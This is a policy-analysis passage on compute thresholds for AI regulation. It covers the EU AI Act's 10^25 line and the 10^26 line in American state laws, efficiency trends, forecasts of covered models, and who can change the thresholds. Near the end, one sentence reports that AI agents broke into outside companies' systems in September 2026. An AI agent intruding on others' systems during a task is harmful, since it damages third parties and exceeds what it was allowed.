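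Computing power has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Smaller developers can still rent chips from most of these companies, but the trend gives little support to the idea that the means to train very large models are spreading widely.

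A rule at 10^25 operations already covered more than the technology giants and the handful of companies that lead the field. Inflection was a startup when it announced in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 with 10^25 operations, almost exactly the European threshold. The group also included two other young companies, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, as well as Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company. All of them had far more money than a typical startup.

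A company that crosses the threshold doesn't necessarily stay above it. Epoch AI estimates that two of Zhipu's 2024 models took 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, both above the 10^25 line. In December 2025 the company, now called Z.ai, released a better model, GLM-4.7, which Epoch AI estimates took only 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A forecast that assumes training runs keep growing would not predict this drop.

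Other Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run, have stayed below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek used an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train its flagship V3 in December 2024 and 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro in April 2026. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek would need 3 percent more compute than it used for V4-Pro to reach the threshold, and Moonshot would need less than twice what it used for Kimi K2.5, so both could plausibly cross it with their next large models. The European rules would then cover them if they offered those models in Europe, but they would remain far below the American threshold.

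No university has a model of its own on the list of 33. The closest is Tsinghua University, which Epoch AI names as co-developer of Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, each trained with about 4.4 × 10^24 operations. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run of that size costs more than $4 million, which few academic groups could pay without a company's support.

Far fewer developers have passed 10^26. By the same estimates, xAI has done so with Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models implies that it has too. Google may well have, but it doesn't publish its compute totals. None of these is a small company, and no public estimate puts an independent startup, university or Chinese developer above 10^26.

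### How the forecasts look in 2026

Epoch AI's median forecast for 10^26 looks too high compared with the public record. The forecast implied about 10 models above that line at the start of 2026 and 30 at the start of 2027. Epoch AI's August 2026 table puts Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above it, all released in 2025. The count of three is a minimum, because most of the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, have no compute estimate in the table.

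The largest training runs provide better evidence, and they have not kept growing at the expected rate. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, more than a year old. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok 3, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 operations by then, roughly eight times Grok 4's total. Growing eightfold at that rate takes about 16 months. If the forecast's other assumptions held, a delay of that length would move the arrival of the 30th model above 10^26 operations from the start of 2027 to around the spring of 2028.

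*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, gives two reasons for the pause. The first was a shortage of chips. The data analyst Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would occupy at least 200,000 chips and probably more, while OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve its users. The second was that developers had found ways to improve their models with less compute, mainly by training them to reason step by step. OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

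The pause was temporary in You's view, and he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 until 2027. Companies were building much larger data centers and running out of easy gains from reasoning. If he was right, the forecasts for 10^26 are a year or two early, and growth could be fast once the new data centers are in use. For now, the conservative scenario, with about 10 models at the start of 2027, seems closer to the truth than the median. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released many models in 2026, so 10 is easy to believe, but 30 is much harder to believe because most of Anthropic's models stayed below 10^26.

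The forecast for 10^25 depends less on the largest runs, since many developers can already train at that level. If they kept adding models at the early 2025 pace of about 24 a year, the total would rise from 33 in June 2025 to about 117 at the end of 2028. That is well below Kumar and Manning's median of 165 but inside their interval of 103 to 306. A regulator in Brussels should therefore plan for about 100 models above its threshold, even if developers add them no faster than in early 2025.

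All of these comparisons depend on outsiders' estimates of training compute. If a developer reveals too little about a model or the chips used to train it, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. When the researchers tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the true 1.0 × 10^24. They also listed 22 models that they thought were below 10^25 FLOP but might be above it, so the true count above that line in June 2025 could have been as high as 55.

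A revised estimate can change which law appears to apply to a model. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, below the American threshold. Its 2026 estimate is almost six times higher, at 3.8 × 10^26, which is well above the threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch first gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and later gave none.

Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" if within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is "speculative," so the true total could be anywhere from 5 × 10^23, a twentieth of the European threshold, to 4.5 × 10^26, above the American one. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3 percent below the European threshold, is "likely."

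## What does more efficient training do to compute lines and to capability lines?

Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation. Developers also get more capability from each operation than they used to, mainly through better algorithms and training data, and these gains have been much larger than the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes these gains as a shift in the curve that relates training compute to capability. After the shift, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or greater capability with the same compute.

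As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models, because developers can build them without crossing it. A fixed capability threshold still covers those models, but it also covers developers with smaller and smaller budgets.

### How fast efficiency is rising

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute it saves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) defines one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same performance with half the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

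To get this figure, they first had to compare models that had never taken the same tests. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, cannot separate two models that both score near zero or near 100 percent. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then fitted a capability number to each model and a difficulty number to each benchmark, much like the ratings of chess players and chess puzzles. GPT-4, as of March 2023, scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related capability to compute:

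C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods for models of several sizes, so the differences between them come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly saving in compute:

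exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The table below also assumes that chip performance per dollar rises by 49 percent a year and that a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million in 2026.

| Years from 2026 | Price of 10^26 operations | Compute for the capability that took 10^26 in 2026 | Price of that capability |
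|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | $67 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $11 million |
| 2 | $45 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.3 million |
| 3 | $30 million | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.14 million |

A startup that can spend at most $2 million per training run could not afford 10^26 operations until about 2036. But because training is becoming more efficient, as early as 2028 it could afford to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today.

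The sixfold rate is a rough central estimate. Across the three Llama generations, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Llama 3.1 gives a rate of about 20, which the researchers trust less because they can't explain why its k is so low. The two earlier generations give 5 and 4. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), an informal assessment on the Alignment Forum, estimates about 4.5. The compute needed for a capability falls tenfold in 20 months at a rate of 4, in 15 months at 6 and in 9 months at 20. At any of these three rates, a capability that first appears at the American threshold of 10^26 would be available at the European threshold of 10^25 in less than two years.

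Small developers may not get the full benefit, because many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to the Transformer, the design behind most language models, which replaced an older one in 2017 and 2018 and whose advantage also grew with scale. The formula used by Ho and colleagues assumes the same rate of progress at every scale, which they had too little data to check. The fall from 10^26 to about 10^25 operations is therefore easier to believe than the table's last row, where a $100 million capability costs $140,000 three years later.

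By the same estimates, better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) when compute stays fixed. That is roughly the gap between the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for more than half of its progress. Models trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations therefore become more capable each year but stay outside the state laws.

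### Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026

McCandlish disclosed that many of the 2026 Claude models took far less than 10^26 operations to train, which is the best evidence so far that frontier models can stay below the American threshold. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

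Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published a longer explanation, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the same day, December 4. He was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning, and not to cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

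Kaplan agreed that loss is a useful research tool but thought total training compute was a much poorer guide to capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, reports his view that most recent gains have come from algorithms. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run, and without slowing its internal research.

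A frontier developer may still need to be large. Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In late 2025, Transformer described large companies spending heavily on experiments to find more efficient methods. A startup could train a model with fewer than 10^26 operations and still lack the methods that make Anthropic's models so good at that scale, because Anthropic paid for the experiments and doesn't have to publish the results.

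Neither man gave a compute figure for any particular model or said which models fall on each side of the threshold. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models. The strongest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Anthropic didn't say how much compute any of the three took, so outsiders can't tell whether the state laws' duties apply to these models.

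Outsiders can only guess at the missing figures. Vladimir Nesov had estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations for its Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he concluded in a reply to backslashN's LessWrong post that Opus 4.5 through 4.8 were probably below 10^26, while the larger Fable and Mythos models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still be above it. If he is right, the state laws cover Anthropic's most capable models but not the next most capable ones. He also noted that outsiders don't know what numerical precision the company used. Chips perform many more operations per second at low precision, so two training runs on the same chips for the same time can use quite different numbers of operations.

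Anthropic also has an interest in this debate, since it has been urging lawmakers to adopt a lower threshold. But the disclosure concerns its own models, and a lower threshold would subject more of them to the law.

### Other ways to gain capability

Reinforcement learning has loosened the link between compute and capability further. In this stage, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published loss figures with the models' scores on Anthropic's index, as 凤凰网 reports:

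| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models compared but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that the index combines results from different test configurations, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

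The AI Act and the state laws both count compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer can't escape a compute threshold by moving its training there. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one used for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 operations, while OpenAI has published no total for o3. If o3 took less than 10^26, the American threshold covers GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

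Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models. The sixfold estimate uses data only through November 2025, so it may also miss later changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But capability scores haven't sped up to match, and larger training runs also reduce loss, so this does not mean that efficiency is rising seven times faster.

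A finished model can also become much more capable when it computes for longer on each question. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, allowing a model 100 times as much computation per answer typically raises its score from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. In published results, scores rise only about half as steeply with more reinforcement learning, so the same improvement would take roughly 10,000 times as much training in that stage. Computation during use does not add to the training total, so a model that is harmless on a small computing budget can become dangerous on a larger one without any change in that total.

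Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, also saves compute. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then distills it into a model with 30 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 1.8 × 10^24 operations for the smaller model, less than a fifth of the European threshold. The state laws count the smaller model's own training and later changes to it, but their definitions do not mention the compute behind the model that supplied the answers. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute of the final training run understates the compute that went into them. The compute needed to match an existing model may therefore fall faster than sixfold a year for a developer that can train on its outputs.

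### Is compute still a useful first filter?

Critics predicted much of this. In spring 2024, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compared compute with the assets that American law uses to decide how strictly to supervise a bank. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to cross the threshold despite the extra supervision. AI developers already want to use less compute to save money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

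The essay concluded that regulators would have two bad options. If they raised the threshold along with the largest training runs, smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they left it at 10^26 operations, it would eventually cover much of the AI industry. The first prediction has held up well, since capable models now fall below 10^26 even though nobody has raised the threshold. The second hasn't come true, as no public estimate puts an independent startup above 10^26. This is partly because more efficient training lets developers improve their models without larger runs, which slows the growth in coverage that cheaper chips would otherwise cause.

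Others object to compute thresholds because they miss harms that have little to do with a model's general capability. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a simple risk-scoring program that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It wrongly flagged many low-income families and people with dual nationality, and some lost household income to debt collectors or were separated from their children. No threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations would have covered the program. The paper also cites DeepSeek's R1, which performed about as well as much larger American models, as evidence that compute is a poor measure even of capability.

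Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply from autumn 2024, says thresholds are unsuited to problems such as racial bias or sexual deepfakes. They are meant to find models that might have dangerous new abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. Like Heim and Koessler, the article supports using a threshold only as a first filter. Without one, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford.

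The argument about startups is still strong, but the filter works less well than it did in 2024. A first filter can include harmless models, because the tests will clear them, but it fails if it misses many dangerous ones, because nothing later in the process will find them. The article assumed that the most capable language models were consistently those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would appear above the threshold first. Anthropic's disclosure shows that some frontier models in 2026 were below the threshold.

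The article also suggested fixes, such as counting the compute a model uses to answer questions, or covering any model about as capable as those above the threshold. Some versions of SB 1047 included a similarity test of this second kind. Such a test would close part of the gap, but it turns the compute threshold into a capability threshold for any developer below it.

### How soon smaller models catch up

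A fixed capability threshold covers any model that reaches a certain level, however little compute its developer used. The number of developers it covers therefore depends on how quickly others catch up with the frontier. If a developer has the same methods as the leader but only a fraction 1/R of its compute, and efficiency rises by a factor of a each year, the delay in years is:

delay = ln(R) ÷ ln(a)

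At the sixfold rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up with the leader's present model in about 15 months, and one with a hundredth takes about 31 months. Actual models have sometimes been faster:

| Earlier model | Smaller model that passed it | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Cohere's open model (spring 2024) | About 1 year | Benchmarks cited by Hyperdimensional |
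| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 16 months | 1.60 and 1.66 on the scale of Ho and colleagues |
| o1 (December 2024) | o3-mini (January 2025) | Under 2 months | 2.28 and 2.29 on the same scale |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 3 months | 169.9 and 177.4 on Anthropic's index |

Only the first of these examples involves a different company. In the others, a large developer matched its own earlier model with a smaller one, using methods and perhaps model outputs that a startup would not have. Cohere's model had about an eighteenth of GPT-4's parameters, according to Hyperdimensional, but parameter count is a weak guide to how much compute training took. The evidence that frontier abilities soon take fewer resources is therefore stronger than the evidence that they soon spread to small companies.

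Chinese models provide some evidence that capabilities are spreading to more developers. A commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, 100 to 200 times fewer than GPT-4.5. If those models had an ability that a law regulated, it would have to deal with every developer able to train at that scale, and perhaps with anyone who modified a copy of the downloadable weights.

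A small model can also nearly match a larger one in general ability while remaining far behind it in a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (June 2026) described a model that performed close to the larger Opus 4.8 at a lower price but was much weaker than the company's Opus models at cybersecurity tasks. A threshold based on general ability might cover both models, while one based on hacking ability might cover only Opus. The hacking threshold would follow the danger more closely and spare more small developers, but the regulator would need a separate test for every danger it cared about.

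The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, takes a capability approach much further. It would outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Critics such as Reason magazine, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), object that existing systems already have such traits. If they are right, the bill would cover existing developers from its first day, which would be Congress's choice rather than scope creep. But a trait that only the largest developers can produce this year may be within a startup's reach in two or three years, and the startup would then face a ban instead of a reporting duty.

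### Measuring capability before training

A fixed test score is easy to write into a law but goes out of date quickly. On MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, the best language model scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains that a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A lawmaker in 2020 might have thought a threshold of 85 percent would safely single out extraordinary models. By 2025, developers had largely stopped reporting MMLU scores because they no longer distinguished the best models.

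Tests of dangerous abilities are more useful, but they can only be run on a finished or nearly finished model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack. Some have access to the model and others don't, and the difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Recruiting participants, designing a safe simulation and running it with both groups is a serious expense for a company with a $2 million training budget, though a modest one for Google.

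Forecasts could in principle give earlier warning. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some start directly from compute or a model's release date, while others first predict an intermediate measure, such as a rating from human comparisons. But a forecast from compute is still wrong when a developer finds a better method. A forecast from the release date reflects the general trend, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether a particular startup's model will be unusually capable.

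Pachocki favored pre-training loss partly because it is available earlier than most test results. But developers can measure it only once pre-training is under way, and it can't show what reinforcement learning will add. Kaplan warned that developers could also make it look worse with little harm to their business, for example by changing how they end pre-training, because customers don't pay for low loss. Developers have more to lose by weakening the finished product.

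### The pressure to lower a compute threshold

The obvious fix for a compute threshold that misses powerful models is to lower it, but a lower threshold also covers developers with weaker models. Anthropic, for example, has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations, and its disclosure about the 2026 Claude models makes lowering the threshold easier to argue for.

A compute threshold would have to fall sharply to keep covering the same level of capability. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If training efficiency rose sixfold each year, the threshold would have to be about 4.6 × 10^23 three years later to cover the same capability. Even if efficiency rose fourfold each year, it would have to be 1.6 × 10^24, slightly less than Alibaba used to train the small Qwen3-8B. That threshold would extend beyond a handful of frontier developers to Z.ai, DeepSeek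 and Moonshot. At 2026 prices, a training run of that size costs about $1.6 million.

A single smaller cut would soon be outdated. Suppose lawmakers lowered the American threshold to 10^25 operations at the start of 2027. At the sixfold rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations at that point would take only 10^25 by the spring of 2028, and developers could again build it without crossing the threshold. Lawmakers would then face calls for another cut, to a level that many more companies can afford.

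## Who can move the line without a new statute?

Lowering a compute threshold doesn't always take a new law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations itself, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. The American states wrote their threshold of 10^26 into their statutes, and in California only the legislature can replace it. In 2024 and again in 2025, California came close to letting an official set the number. In November 2026 a state report proposed broader rules, but these would need new legislation.

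### How the Commission can change 10^25

Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so by "delegated act," a binding measure it adopts under a power that a law gives it. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. It also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, so a test score could one day be used alongside the compute figure.

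Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

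Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject the delegated act, and rejecting it is hard. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so every absence or abstention helps the Commission. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. In July 2022, opponents of a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments won only 278 of the 353 votes they needed in Parliament, and the act took effect.

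Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but acts already in force stay in force. The power runs for five years from August 1, 2024, then renews for another five unless either institution objects at least three months before the first term ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power about nine months before that term ends, by around November 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that well over a hundred models will be above the threshold by then.

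Under the EU treaties, a delegated act cannot change the "essential elements" of a law, which only the legislature may decide. A company directly affected by a new threshold could ask the EU's courts to annul it on that ground, normally within two months of publication.

At the end of 2026 the threshold is still the 10^25 that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. The Commission has, however, changed the Act's other compute figure, the indicative one for general-purpose models. It raised that figure tenfold simply by revising its draft guidelines, which spared small developers. But Article 97 doesn't apply to guidelines, so Parliament and the Council would have had no veto if the Commission had lowered the figure instead. The guidelines are not binding, and a company could still argue in court that the Act itself doesn't cover its model.

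### Should the threshold go up or down?

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to move the threshold in either direction, and its wording supports arguments for both.

One argument for raising the threshold is that the Act targets models that match the most advanced ones, and that standard rises as the best models improve. If the Commission wanted to cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run, it would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

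The case for lowering it is that a model as capable as those that worried lawmakers in mid-2024 now takes less compute to train. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 88 in two and a half years to cover the same capability:

10^25 ÷ 6^2.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23

This is almost the same as the indicative figure at which a model counts as general-purpose. A threshold that low would erase most of the difference between the Act's two layers and require startups with modest models to carry out systemic-risk assessments. The Commission would have trouble defending it in court, because the two-layer structure looks like an essential element of the law. A smaller cut, to 5 × 10^24 for example, would be easier to defend. It would cover DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, if Epoch AI's estimates are right and the companies offer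 those models in Europe.

A lower threshold could also give companies little time to prepare. Unless the delegated act included a transition period, a startup with a model already on the market might have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the new threshold taking effect. It would, however, have had at least part of the objection period as warning.

The Commission can also let coverage grow by leaving the threshold unchanged. The Act directs it to amend the threshold "when necessary" but sets no date for a review, and a startup would find it hard to get a court to order an increase.

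### Decisions about individual models

The Commission can bring a single model into the upper layer without changing the threshold for anyone else. Under Articles 51 and 52, it may designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider:

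- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end users.

None of these has a minimum, so a model can qualify with little compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which seems to fall just short of 10^25 operations, would still be in the upper layer if the Commission found that it matched the most advanced models.

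The market-reach criterion matters more for small companies. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A startup with a cheap and popular model could reach that number while remaining far from the frontier. The Commission must weigh the other criteria too, so reaching that number would not be enough for designation. But commercial success can still count toward a finding of systemic risk, even though compute thresholds were supposed to exclude it.

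The Commission can also amend Annex XIII by delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can veto. They have no veto over a designation, because it is a decision about one company's model. The company's main protection is the right to challenge the designation in court. After six months it can also ask the Commission to reassess the model, but it must give detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

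A provider whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

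Suppose a startup trains an ordinary chatbot with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 2030. Training would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million if computing keeps getting cheaper at recent rates. The most advanced models would probably be far more capable by then, and the startup could use benchmark results to show this. That ought to be a good argument under the Act's own definition. But dozens of other companies might be making the same argument, and a procedure designed for exceptions would then have the same effect as raising the threshold.

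Under the Act, providers can ask for reassessment only if the Commission designated their model. A provider whose model crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold has no such right, even if the model later becomes obsolete. It must submit any argument against the classification with its notification, when the model is new and most likely to look dangerous.

### The power in the 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce more freedom than the Commission has. The order required companies to report on their most powerful models and computing clusters, and required the secretary to define which ones were covered and update the definition regularly. The secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but the order listed no criteria for the definition. Congress could have stopped a change only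 by passing a law.

The 10^26 figure was a default that applied until the secretary chose something else. The order also set defaults for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data, and for clusters with a fast internal network and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second.

The Commerce Department came close to using the power once. In September 2024 it proposed a reporting rule, with 30 days for public comment, that kept the 10^26 threshold for models. For clusters, the rule raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which made the trigger slightly harder to meet. President Trump ended the power by revoking the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

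### How California kept the decision with its legislature

The 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, was also meant to be temporary. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the state's Government Operations Agency would have set that figure from January 1, 2027, along with the separate fine-tuning figure, which started at 3 × 10^25. The old numbers would have stayed in force until the agency acted, and it would then have updated its regulations every year with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. An earlier version, described in a committee analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, gave the task to a "Frontier Model Division" under that board.

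Without a new law, the agency could have narrowed SB 1047 but hardly broadened it, because it could not change the bill's cost floors. The floor for newly trained models was $100 million, which buys about 10^26 operations at Grok 4's cost per operation, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have brought in almost no new models. The bill would also have raised the floors with inflation.

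The agency would have had more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold, from 3 × 10^25 operations to about 10^25, because the cost floor for fine-tuning was $10 million, which buys about 10^25 operations at the same price.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself." Yet SB 1047 included a procedure for updating its compute thresholds, while under SB 53, which he signed a year later, only the legislature can change the thresholds.

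SB 53 originally had such a procedure too. In July 2025 its author, state senator Scott Wiener, described it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as applying only to a few well-resourced companies. The draft of that month, summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), used 10^26 operations to define a "large developer" until the end of 2026. After that, the attorney general could redefine the term by regulation every year. The definition had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards, and the attorney general had to consider:

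- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover it;
- how simple the test was to apply;
- whether outsiders could verify the answer.

The draft also addressed the fear that an official would extend the law to startups. The regulations had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the attorney general concluded that developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, might also create a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to report this promptly to the legislature and propose a way to manage the risk, but could not add those developers to the definition without a new law allowing it.

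Despite this safeguard, lawmakers had removed the power by September to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and sends its recommendations to the legislature. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider much the same factors as the attorney general would have, but only lawmakers can change the definitions.

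The September amendments also helped create the gap that Anthropic's December disclosure exposed. Under the July draft, a developer with one model above 10^26 counted as a large developer, and the duties applied to its other foundation models too. It could leave a model out of its safety plan only if it explained why that model posed no serious catastrophic risk. The September version excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, including most of Anthropic's 2026 models. California could close this gap by restoring the July wording, without lowering the threshold or covering more companies.

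SB 53 gives one agency, the Office of Emergency Services, some power to make rules. The office can designate federal laws or guidance that meet the statute's conditions, so that companies don't have to report the same thing under two systems. This changes how a developer complies, but not which developers the law covers.

New York and Illinois also set the numbers in their statutes, so a general power to make rules would not let an agency replace them. The agency might use that power to settle points the statute leaves unclear, such as how to count operations across a long series of training runs, and a strict counting rule could push a borderline developer over the threshold. An agency would need an express grant of power, like the one in SB 1047, to change the number itself.

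### California's report of November 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of SB 1047, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

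Under the report's most sweeping proposal, the state would set baseline safety standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Read literally, this would cover companies far below any compute threshold in American law, so a startup that fine-tuned a small open model might need an independent test.

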